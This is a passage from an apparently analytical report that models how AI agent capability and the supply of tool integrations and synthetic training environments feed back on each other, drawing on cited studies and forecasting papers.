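The first row is the least plausible, because the early adoption of MCP must have contributed a good deal.

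We get a more useful estimate by asking how many tools would be missing without AI authorship. With a four-month doubling time, capability rose about 9.5-fold in the thirteen months. If none of the AI-coauthored tools would exist without AI, the final stock was 1.57 times as large as it would otherwise have been, and g = ln 1.57 / ln 9.5 = 0.2. If only a third of them depended on AI to exist, as research on ordinary software repositories roughly suggests, g is about 0.06.

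New servers reflect the recent response better than the whole stock does. By the earlier calculation, AI authorship multiplied the number of new servers by at most 1.06 in January 2025 and 2.6 in February 2026. This puts g at up to 0.4, or about 0.1 if a third of the AI-coauthored servers are additional.

Unlabelled AI assistance could make these figures too low. They could also be too high, because they include the effects of price cuts, marketing and everything else that spread coding agents, not just capability. They don't measure h, the response through demand. Even so, the contribution of AI-written code to g has probably been far below 1.6, and 0.5 would be a high estimate.

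### Tools as training environments

In the model so far, capability affects supply, but supply may also affect capability. Stein describes agents that create their own tools as a form of recursive self-improvement. In the supply equation, creating tools by itself only increases I, because the language model behind the agents stays the same. Higher capability leads to further gains in capability only if the additional tools also help developers train better models.

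Tool integrations can help models improve because models need practice using tools. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the actions that led to success more likely. For tool use, this requires tools that respond to calls, tasks to attempt and a way to check the results. Researchers call this setup an environment.

Published MCP servers are an obvious source of training environments, but few are suitable. For *TOUCAN*, Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues (2025) collected about 2,800 servers from GitHub and Smithery in June 2025. They kept only the 871 hosted servers that needed no third-party credentials, then dropped those whose tools failed in a test, leaving 495. Filtering out servers that needed credentials excluded widely used services such as GitHub and Notion. Permission requirements and broken tools therefore limit the supply of training material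 much as they limit deployed agents.

Even a working server may fail under the load of training, which can involve thousands of calls to the same tool. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes live MCP servers as rate-limited and unstable at scale. The models' developers instead simulate the server with a language model, which reads the tool's documentation and input schema, checks the arguments of each call and makes up a realistic reply. The documentation still comes from published servers on Smithery that an agent can reach and whose tools return real data. An additional published server can therefore contribute to training even if the model being trained never calls it.

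Other methods also build on existing tool definitions. *ToolVerse* (2026) automatically converts them into executable MCP environments, and *ASTRA* (2026) cites AutoForge, a system that works from tool documentation. *ASTRA* contrasts such methods with hand-designed environments, whose cost limits their number and variety.

### Environments without an outside service

Developers can also do without published tools altogether. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, had GPT-5 write 1,000 complete environments, starting from little more than the names of 100 popular websites. For an online shop, the process would run as follows:

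1. The model describes the shop and writes ten tasks that a customer might want done.
2. It designs a database that can support those tasks and fills it with invented products, customers and orders.
3. It designs the tools that an agent would need and writes them as an MCP server. Calling a tool reads or changes the database.
4. For each task, it writes code that compares the database before and after the agent's attempt. A language model uses this comparison and the record of the attempt to decide whether the agent succeeded.

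After each coding step, the system runs the code and returns any error to GPT-5 for correction. Attempts to generate the database, sample data and server code succeeded 87 to 88 per cent of the time. Model fees were $57.09 per 100 environments, or about 57 cents each, and an environment had 35 tools on average. Designing the tools was the largest expense, at $23.74 per 100 environments. The environments are nontrivial, since the average server has nearly 2,000 lines of code and an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed only 62.6 per cent of the tasks.

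The online shop has no owner who could refuse access, and Wang and colleagues assume that the agent has already logged in. Unlike the company in the first example, a developer who builds practice environments never runs out of permitted integrations, and doesn't have to deal with rate limits or changes to someone else's API. Better models should therefore continue to increase the supply of practice tools after a lack of permission has stopped the growth of useful integrations.

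*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a similar method at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. An agent gathers data on a subject such as travel, stores it in a database and writes functions for searching it, for example one that lists all hotels in a city. It then writes a simple task, a solution and a program that checks answers. The solution may access the data only through the functions. The agent gradually makes the task harder and writes more functions if the existing ones are no longer enough. DeepSeek kept tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 1,827 environments and 4,417 tasks.

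The largest of these collections is comparable in size to the public stock of tools:

| Source | Environments | Tools | What responds to a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 495 | Over 2,000 | A live MCP server |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,000 | 35,062 | Generated code with a database |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | 1,827 | No total given | Generated code with a database |
| *SynthTools* | 6,800 | 73,883 | A language model |

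*SynthTools* (2025) alone contains 42 per cent as many tools as Stein found in public servers. *EnvSched* (2026) lists two other recent collections that are smaller, with 85 and 191 environments.

Most of these tools connect an agent to invented data rather than to an outside service, so they are not integrations and add nothing to I. If they raise deployed capability, they do so by improving the language model.

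### How much training on tools improves models

Xu and colleagues give the most detailed figures. Three existing models used the 495 servers to complete tasks, which produced 1.5 million records of tool use. The researchers then trained three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model, on about 119,000 selected records. BFCL V3 tests whether a model calls functions correctly, and τ²-bench simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company:

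| Model | BFCL V3 before | BFCL V3 after | τ²-bench before | τ²-bench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55.1% | 58.3% | 16.1% | 17.8% |
| 14 billion | 57.7% | 65.1% | 24.5% | 30.4% |
| 32 billion | 61.7% | 70.5% | 29.4% | 31.6% |

Not every part of the tests improved. On the telecoms tasks, the smallest model's score fell from 16.7 to 10.5 per cent.

These gains don't show what a larger number of tools would add. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the researchers added the kinds of training data one after another. Ordinary records of tool use raised its BFCL score by 2.5 points. Examples in which none of the available tools fits the request raised it by another 4.6 points. The researchers made those examples by pairing requests with the wrong servers, which requires no new tools. The trained models also learned from records produced by other models, including the much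 larger Kimi K2, so some of the improvement may be ability transferred from those models.

DeepSeek's experiment comes closer to testing whether generated tools can improve a strong model. The company trained an intermediate version of DeepSeek-V3.2 with reinforcement learning on only the synthetic tasks. Performance improved substantially on τ²-bench and on two benchmarks that use MCP servers, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe. An earlier model whose reinforcement learning covered only search and coding didn't improve on any of the three. According to DeepSeek, training had not included the tools in these benchmarks, so the model had learned something general about using tools.

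The synthetic tasks were also hard enough to be useful. On a sample of 50, the model that DeepSeek used to create them solved 12 per cent at the first attempt, while the best competitor solved 62 per cent. But the synthetic tasks made up only about 5 per cent of the roughly 85,000 agent tasks used to train the final model, so that model's overall results can't be used to measure their effect.

Wang and colleagues likewise report that training only in their synthetic environments transferred to three benchmarks that the environments were not designed for. *SynthTools* reports that Qwen3 models of several sizes improved on several benchmarks, some of which use real APIs, and concludes that skills from synthetic tools "may transfer to some real environments".

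All this makes it likely that tools can improve models, but the supply model requires an estimate of how much capability changes when the stock of tools grows by one per cent. Comparing a model before and after training on a single collection doesn't provide that estimate. Researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tools and measure the difference in capability. They would also have to express that difference on the same scale as C, since a few points on BFCL don't translate into a longer task horizon.

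### The feedback multiplier

Let f be the elasticity of capability with respect to the stock of integrations, and let R stand for all other research input, such as computing power and better training methods. Capability and supply then depend on each other:

ln C = ln R + f ln I

ln I = g ln C + ln X

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

ln C = ln R + fg ln C + f ln X

Collecting the terms with C on the left and dividing by 1 − fg gives

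ln C = (ln R + f ln X) / (1 − fg)

The feedback thus multiplies the effect of an increase in research input by 1 / (1 − fg). If f is 0.1 and g is 0.5, the multiplier is 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05.

Adding up the rounds of feedback gives the same result. Suppose better research raises capability by 1 per cent. Supply then rises by 0.5 per cent, and the additional integrations raise capability by another 0.05 per cent. In the next round, supply rises by 0.025 per cent and capability by 0.0025 per cent. The total increase in capability approaches 1.053 per cent, nearly all of it from the initial improvement and the first round of feedback.

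A round takes time, because developers have to collect the tools and train a new model on them. With such small values, however, later rounds hardly matter. The choice of f and g matters much more:

| f | g | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.18 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 5.0 |

Using the naive estimate of 1.6 for g would make a negligible effect noticeable, or enormous if f is large. If fg reached 1, each round would be at least as large as the one before and the total would grow without limit. Nothing in the training studies suggests that fg is near 1. Also, g should fall as permission becomes scarce, and f should fall once developers have more practice tools than they can use.

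The feedback is another reason to distrust the naive estimate. Suppose g is zero, but the spread of the protocol leads people to write more tools, and developers use those tools to train better models. The number of tools and model capability would then rise together, and an observer could mistake the effect of tools on capability for an effect of capability on tools.

Synthetic tools call for a separate term, because they can improve models without adding to I. Let k be the elasticity of their supply with respect to capability, and s the elasticity of capability with respect to their number. The multiplier becomes

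1 / (1 − fg − sk)

If developers rely on tools that their own models generate, f could be close to zero while sk is not. With f at zero, s at 0.1 and k at 1, the multiplier is 1.11. Capability would then grow faster because models write tools, but the number of published integrations would not affect its growth.

A forecaster shouldn't multiply the observed trend in capability by the feedback multiplier, whichever route the feedback takes. DeepSeek was already training on generated tools in 2025, so the four-month doubling time includes whatever those tools contributed. The multiplier applies to changes in research input and alters an extrapolated trend only if f, g, s or k changes.

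## How forecasts of agent capability change

The supply equation predicts how many working integrations exist. To predict what agents can accomplish with them, a forecaster needs a second equation:

ln D = a ln C + b ln I

*D* is deployed capability, *C* is model capability and *I* is the stock of working integrations. A 1 per cent rise in model capability alone raises *D* by *a* per cent, and a 1 per cent rise in integrations alone raises it by *b* per cent. Like the supply model, this equation is an illustration devised for this report.

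Substituting the supply equation, ln I = g ln C + ln X, gives

ln D = (a + bg) ln C + b ln X

The total effect of capability is therefore a + bg. Better models raise D directly, by a, and also lead to more integrations, which raise D by bg. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule in a model of AI research: it multiplies the elasticities along each path from one variable to another, then adds the products.

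Suppose a is 0.8, b is 0.3 and g is 0.5. All three values are invented, and 0.5 is high for the effect of AI-written code. The total effect is then 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.95.

Suppose that in a normal year ln C grows by 1.0 and ln X by 0.7. A log growth of 1.0 means that a quantity becomes about 2.7 times as large. Integrations then grow by 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.7 = 1.2, and deployed capability grows by 1.16, or about 3.2-fold:

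| Source of growth in D | Calculation | Log growth |
|---|---|---|
| Better models, used with the same integrations | 0.8 × 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Integrations that exist because models improved | 0.3 × 0.5 × 1.0 | 0.15 |
| Integrations due to outside drivers | 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Total | | 1.16 |

In a normal year, a forecaster who treats integrations as exogenous and extends their past growth of 1.2 gets 0.8 + 0.3 × 1.2 = 1.16, the same result as a forecaster who treats them as endogenous.

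### Counting integrations twice

A forecaster can easily go wrong even in a normal year. Suppose they have past figures for D and C but none for integrations. D grew by 1.16 whenever C grew by 1.0, so the fitted slope is 1.16. This exceeds the total effect of 0.95 because outside drivers were also adding integrations in those years, and the slope includes their contribution as well as that of capability.

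Extending this slope gives the right answer as long as everything keeps growing at its past pace. But a forecaster who reads that integrations are multiplying may add 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36 for growth the slope already includes. This raises the forecast to 1.52, or 4.6-fold growth instead of 3.2-fold. After three years of the same mistake, the predicted level of D is almost three times too high.

What to add for integrations depends on what the slope already contains:

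| Slope on C | What the slope contains | What to add for integrations | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Better models with a fixed set of tools | 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36 | 1.16 |
| 0.95 | Also the integrations that better models add | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 1.16 |
| 1.16 | Everything that grew alongside capability | Nothing | 1.16 |

Published forecasts contain more than one kind of slope. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted how well agents would do on several benchmarks in January 2026. They tested 17 models with the same simple scaffold (the program that passes a model's commands to its tools and returns the results) and the same three tools: a shell, a Python interpreter and a file editor. Their "low-elicitation" forecast takes the tools as given, so its slope belongs in the first row.

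The "high-elicitation" forecast also uses the best publicly reported scores, which other developers achieved with better tools and prompts and more computing power per task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33 per cent of the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold and 62.2 per cent with the best public one. The two forecasts for this benchmark in January 2026 were 54 and 87 per cent. The forecasts for Cybench, a set of computer-security tasks, were closer together, at 55 and 66 per cent, probably because developers had put less effort into tuning agents for it.

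The higher figures already include some progress in tools, so a forecaster who started from 87 per cent and added a gain for better tools would count that progress twice.

Holding the tools fixed, as the simple scaffold does, makes differences between models easier to interpret, and the rest of the method needs only public information. Pimpale and colleagues use a model's release date to predict its Elo rating, which comes from users' choices between pairs of answers, and then use that rating to predict its benchmark score. On older data, the typical error for leading models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from the release date.

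Fixing a bug in a repository doesn't require a calendar or a payment service. An agent that can run commands can write most of the code it needs, so a larger supply of published integrations would hardly change its score. The forecast is less informative about office work that involves a dozen separate services.

An earlier paper, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), tried to measure what tools contribute. It expressed the benefit of each improvement as a "compute-equivalent gain", which is how many times more training compute a model would need to reach the same score without the improvement. For example, Toolformer is a fairly small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much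 compute to train. The gain on those tests was therefore more than 20. Teaching the model to use the tools took only about 0.1 per cent of its original training compute.

These results are the best argument for including tools in a forecast. In 2023, a forecast based only on the size of training runs would have missed large gains that many people could produce cheaply. But b can't be estimated from these figures, because they compare a model with five tools to a model with none, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. The first search engine also presumably helps far more than the thousandth server.

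Davidson and colleagues also take the tools as given. Researchers invent them, and the labour involved isn't estimated. They note that some improvements work only with sufficiently large models. This dependence on capability differs from g, because better models then get more out of the same tools even if nobody adds any. In the equation, b would rise with C, but they don't estimate by how much.

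### When capability growth changes

The table compares exogenous and endogenous forecasts for a year in which capability stalls and a year in which its growth doubles. Outside drivers keep growing by 0.7 in every row, and the endogenous forecast is correct by construction:

| Growth in C | Integrations exogenous | Integrations endogenous | D fitted to C alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0 |
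| 1.0 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 2.0 | 1.96 | 2.11 | 2.32 |

If capability stalls, integrations grow by only 0.7, but the exogenous forecaster still expects 1.2. The forecaster therefore predicts growth in D of 0.36 instead of 0.21, which makes the forecast of D about 16 per cent too high after one year. If capability growth doubles, the forecaster leaves out the additional integrations and predicts growth in D of 1.96 instead of 2.11, or 7.1-fold instead of 8.2-fold.

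The last column is worse in both cases. A forecaster who fitted D to C alone expects no growth when capability stalls, because the fit attributes growth caused by outside drivers to capability. A forecast based only on the calendar date would stay at 1.16 in every row.

### What would continue during a stall

In *Scale, schlep, and systems*, published by Planned Obsolescence in 2023, AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra separates the growth of training runs from "schlep", the tedious work of turning a model into a useful product. Schlep includes writing better prompts, training a model on specialised data and connecting it to tools. Cotra argues that language models would probably bring major economic change within a decade even if nobody trained a model larger than GPT-4.

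Her best evidence is ChatGPT, which used essentially the same technology as the earlier InstructGPT. InstructGPT's users were mostly researchers, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within about two months. The main differences were presentation, ease of use and marketing. A forecaster who looked only at the underlying model would have had no reason to expect such a difference in adoption.

In the equation, schlep that people do is one of the outside drivers. Cotra doesn't discuss models doing it themselves, so the supply of integrations is exogenous in her argument. She does, however, expect larger models and better products to reinforce each other. The endogenous forecast of 0.21 supports her main point, since D still grows during the stall. It also suggests that growth would be slower than the past pace of schlep implies, because some of that work depended on models getting better.

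Because the stock of integrations adjusts slowly, growth in the first year of a stall would fall somewhere between 0.21 and 0.36.

Demand could make the eventual slowdown much larger. In the example, outside drivers grow by 0.7 a year. Suppose 0.4 of this happens only because better agents attract more users, who then want more integrations. If capability stalls, that part stops too, leaving 0.3, and D eventually grows by 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 a year. An exogenous forecast of 0.36 would be four times the actual rate. The forecast therefore needs the total response of supply, g + h, not just g.

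### Whether capability growth could speed up by itself

Growth in capability could double if AI systems sped up the research that produces their successors. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this would lead to "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress speeds up even without more researchers or computing power. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, and estimate the strength of the loop in three steps:

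1. A 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms, which corresponds to a log growth of 1.0, raises a model's ECI score by about 6.5 points.
2. Each additional point raises research productivity by some percentage. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, after models had gained about 16 points. This works out at ln 4 / 16, or about 9 per cent a point.
3. Algorithms and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so a given increase in effort should eventually improve algorithms by about the same proportion.

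With these numbers, the first improvement of 1.0 leads to a second of about 6.5 × 0.087 = 0.56. Each round is smaller than the one before, so the feedback speeds up progress but can't sustain an acceleration. Sustained acceleration would require each point to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

The researchers think the engineers' fourfold estimate is very likely too high, but they also think the effect of each point has been growing, so the threshold may not be far off. In a note about an earlier version of the paper, published by METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

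Their models have no variable for tools or integrations. The 16 points are counted from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released together with Claude Code, so the engineers' reported gain includes the benefit of a new coding agent and later improvements to it. Like the slope of 1.16 in the earlier example, it combines the effects of better models and better tools. If a third of the gain, measured in logarithms, came from tools that would have improved anyway, each point would be worth about 6 per cent instead of 9. The one third is hypothetical, since nobody seems to have separated the two effects.

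Leaving out a separate term for tools can still be reasonable. If better models cause the tools to improve, that improvement is part of the total feedback. Measuring the total directly also requires fewer unknowns than modelling every path, and Cunningham and colleagues already lack good data on how capability affects research. A separate term becomes necessary only if tools and models stop improving together.

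Forecasters can't infer the strength of the feedback from past growth. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point with another model of AI research, in which progress can be rapid without self-amplification, and self-amplification can begin before progress visibly accelerates. Likewise, while capability keeps growing at its past pace, forecasters can't separate the effect of g from the effect of outside drivers.

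### Whether faster progress would reach users

Even a real acceleration might be confined to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help with other economically valuable work. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones kept improving at their old pace. A forecast for office agents that used the faster growth in the equation for D would then be too high.

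The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a more general reason to expect slow change. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they divide the path from a new model to its effects on society into four stages. Developers first improve the model and then build products with it. Users then learn to work with the products, and finally organisations and laws change to accommodate them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each stage has its own speed limit and that better models don't remove the limits on adoption. In a set of slides on the same project, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

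The case is strongest where the obstacle isn't technical. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century equipment, although the drawbacks of not modernising have become obvious. Users can also be slow to adopt what is already available. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, hardly anyone used ChatGPT's "thinking" models nearly a year after the first release. Use rose sharply only when GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically.

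This view also makes integration supply largely exogenous, but for a different reason from Cotra's. She expects people to keep doing integration work whether or not models improve, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to keep limiting the results of that work. Suppose permissions hold the growth of usable integrations to 0.2 a year, however good the models become. If capability growth doubles, D then grows by 0.8 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 1.66. A forecaster who extrapolated the past growth in integrations would predict 1.96, because they correctly treated integrations as exogenous but wrongly assumed that the old trend would continue.

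Two points limit how far this argument applies to D. First, writing integrations is part of the second stage, building products, which coding agents have clearly made easier. Second, D measures what agents can accomplish with the integrations available, while Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with effects on the economy and society. Deployed capability could grow eightfold in a year while most companies changed very little, and both forecasts would be correct.

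Reliability is another reason a better model may add less to D than its benchmark scores suggest. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a researcher in conversation with Cotra finds agents that write research reports more useful than agents that shop on the web, because the report writers produce text and don't take costly actions in the real world. A user can ignore a bad paragraph but may have to pay for a wrong order. Since many integrations exist to let agents take such actions, a forecaster might need a smaller value of a for shopping than for writing reports.

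### Uncertainty that the two drivers share

Forecasters usually want a range as well as a central estimate. Suppose the standard deviation, a measure of how far the outcome typically falls from the forecast, is 0.3 for growth in C and 0.2 for growth in X. If the two are independent, the standard deviation for growth in integrations is

√((0.5 × 0.3)² + 0.2²) = 0.25

A forecaster who treats C and I as separate, independent drivers would combine 0.3 and 0.25 like this:

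√((0.8 × 0.3)² + (0.3 × 0.25)²) = 0.25

But C and I aren't independent, because an unexpectedly good model also leads to more integrations than expected. In this example, their correlation is 0.6. The correct calculation starts from C and X and uses the total effect of capability:

√((0.95 × 0.3)² + (0.3 × 0.2)²) = 0.29

This small difference matters more for extreme outcomes. If the errors follow a bell curve, the 95 per cent range for growth in D widens from 1.9–5.2-fold to 1.8–5.6-fold, and the chance that D grows more than sixfold rises from 0.6 to 1.5 per cent. Someone who relied on the lower figure when planning safeguards against a sudden jump in what agents can do would underestimate that risk by more than half.

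If a simulation draws model progress (C) and integration growth (I) separately, it produces too many cases in which a fast year for models coincides with a slow year for integrations. The remedy is to draw random values for C and for the other influences on integrations, such as demand (X), and then calculate I from both. If better models also raise demand, X depends on C, and the simulation has to include that link.

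Pimpale and colleagues avoid this error because they never forecast tools separately. They repeatedly resample their data points and refit the curves, so the high-elicitation data keep any link between models and tools. With high elicitation, they expected agents to reach 90 per cent on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95 per cent range from October 2025 to September 2027. This range reflects uncertainty about the fitted curves but not possible changes in how developers train models, which the researchers acknowledge could make their forecasts too low.

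### When the distinction does not matter

The error from treating integrations as exogenous is easy to calculate:

error in ln D = b × g × (change in the yearly growth of C)

The error is negligible if any one of the three factors is close to zero. The table shows its size after one year in which capability growth stalls or doubles, a change of 1.0 in either direction:

| b | Response of supply to capability | Error in ln D | Error in D |
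|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | About 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | About 3% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 | About 3% |
| 0.3 | 0.9, including demand | 0.27 | About 31% |

An error of 0.03 would be negligible next to the forecast's standard deviation of 0.29. The second row is the most relevant to AI authorship because the better estimates of its effect on supply were around 0.1. Only the last row, in which demand also responds strongly to capability, has an error about as large as the standard deviation.

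A small b is plausible for agents that already have integrations with the main services, or that can write code or use a browser when an integration is missing. No published study seems to have measured b. Researchers could estimate it by giving the same model 10, 100 and 1,000 integrations and counting how many of a company's real tasks it completes. They would have to choose the tasks before the integrations, since a test built around the available tools would make every tool look useful.

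Improvements in agent capability can have almost no effect on the supply of integrations, either because fixed-rule converters already generate them or because tool owners refuse access. In both cases, a forecaster can treat the number of integrations as exogenous, but should still ask whether its past growth is likely to continue.

The distinction also doesn't matter for forecasts of benchmark scores if the benchmark already includes the tools. When every model uses the same fixed set, the supply of integrations outside the test doesn't affect the score. When developers choose their own tools, past scores already reflect how those tools improved, so a forecaster who extends the trend doesn't need to adjust for them separately. The distinction does matter when someone uses the score to predict performance at work. For example, an agent may fix 90 per cent of the bugs in a test that provides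 the code and a description of each bug, but at a company that keeps its bug reports in a separate service, it can't start until it has access to that service.
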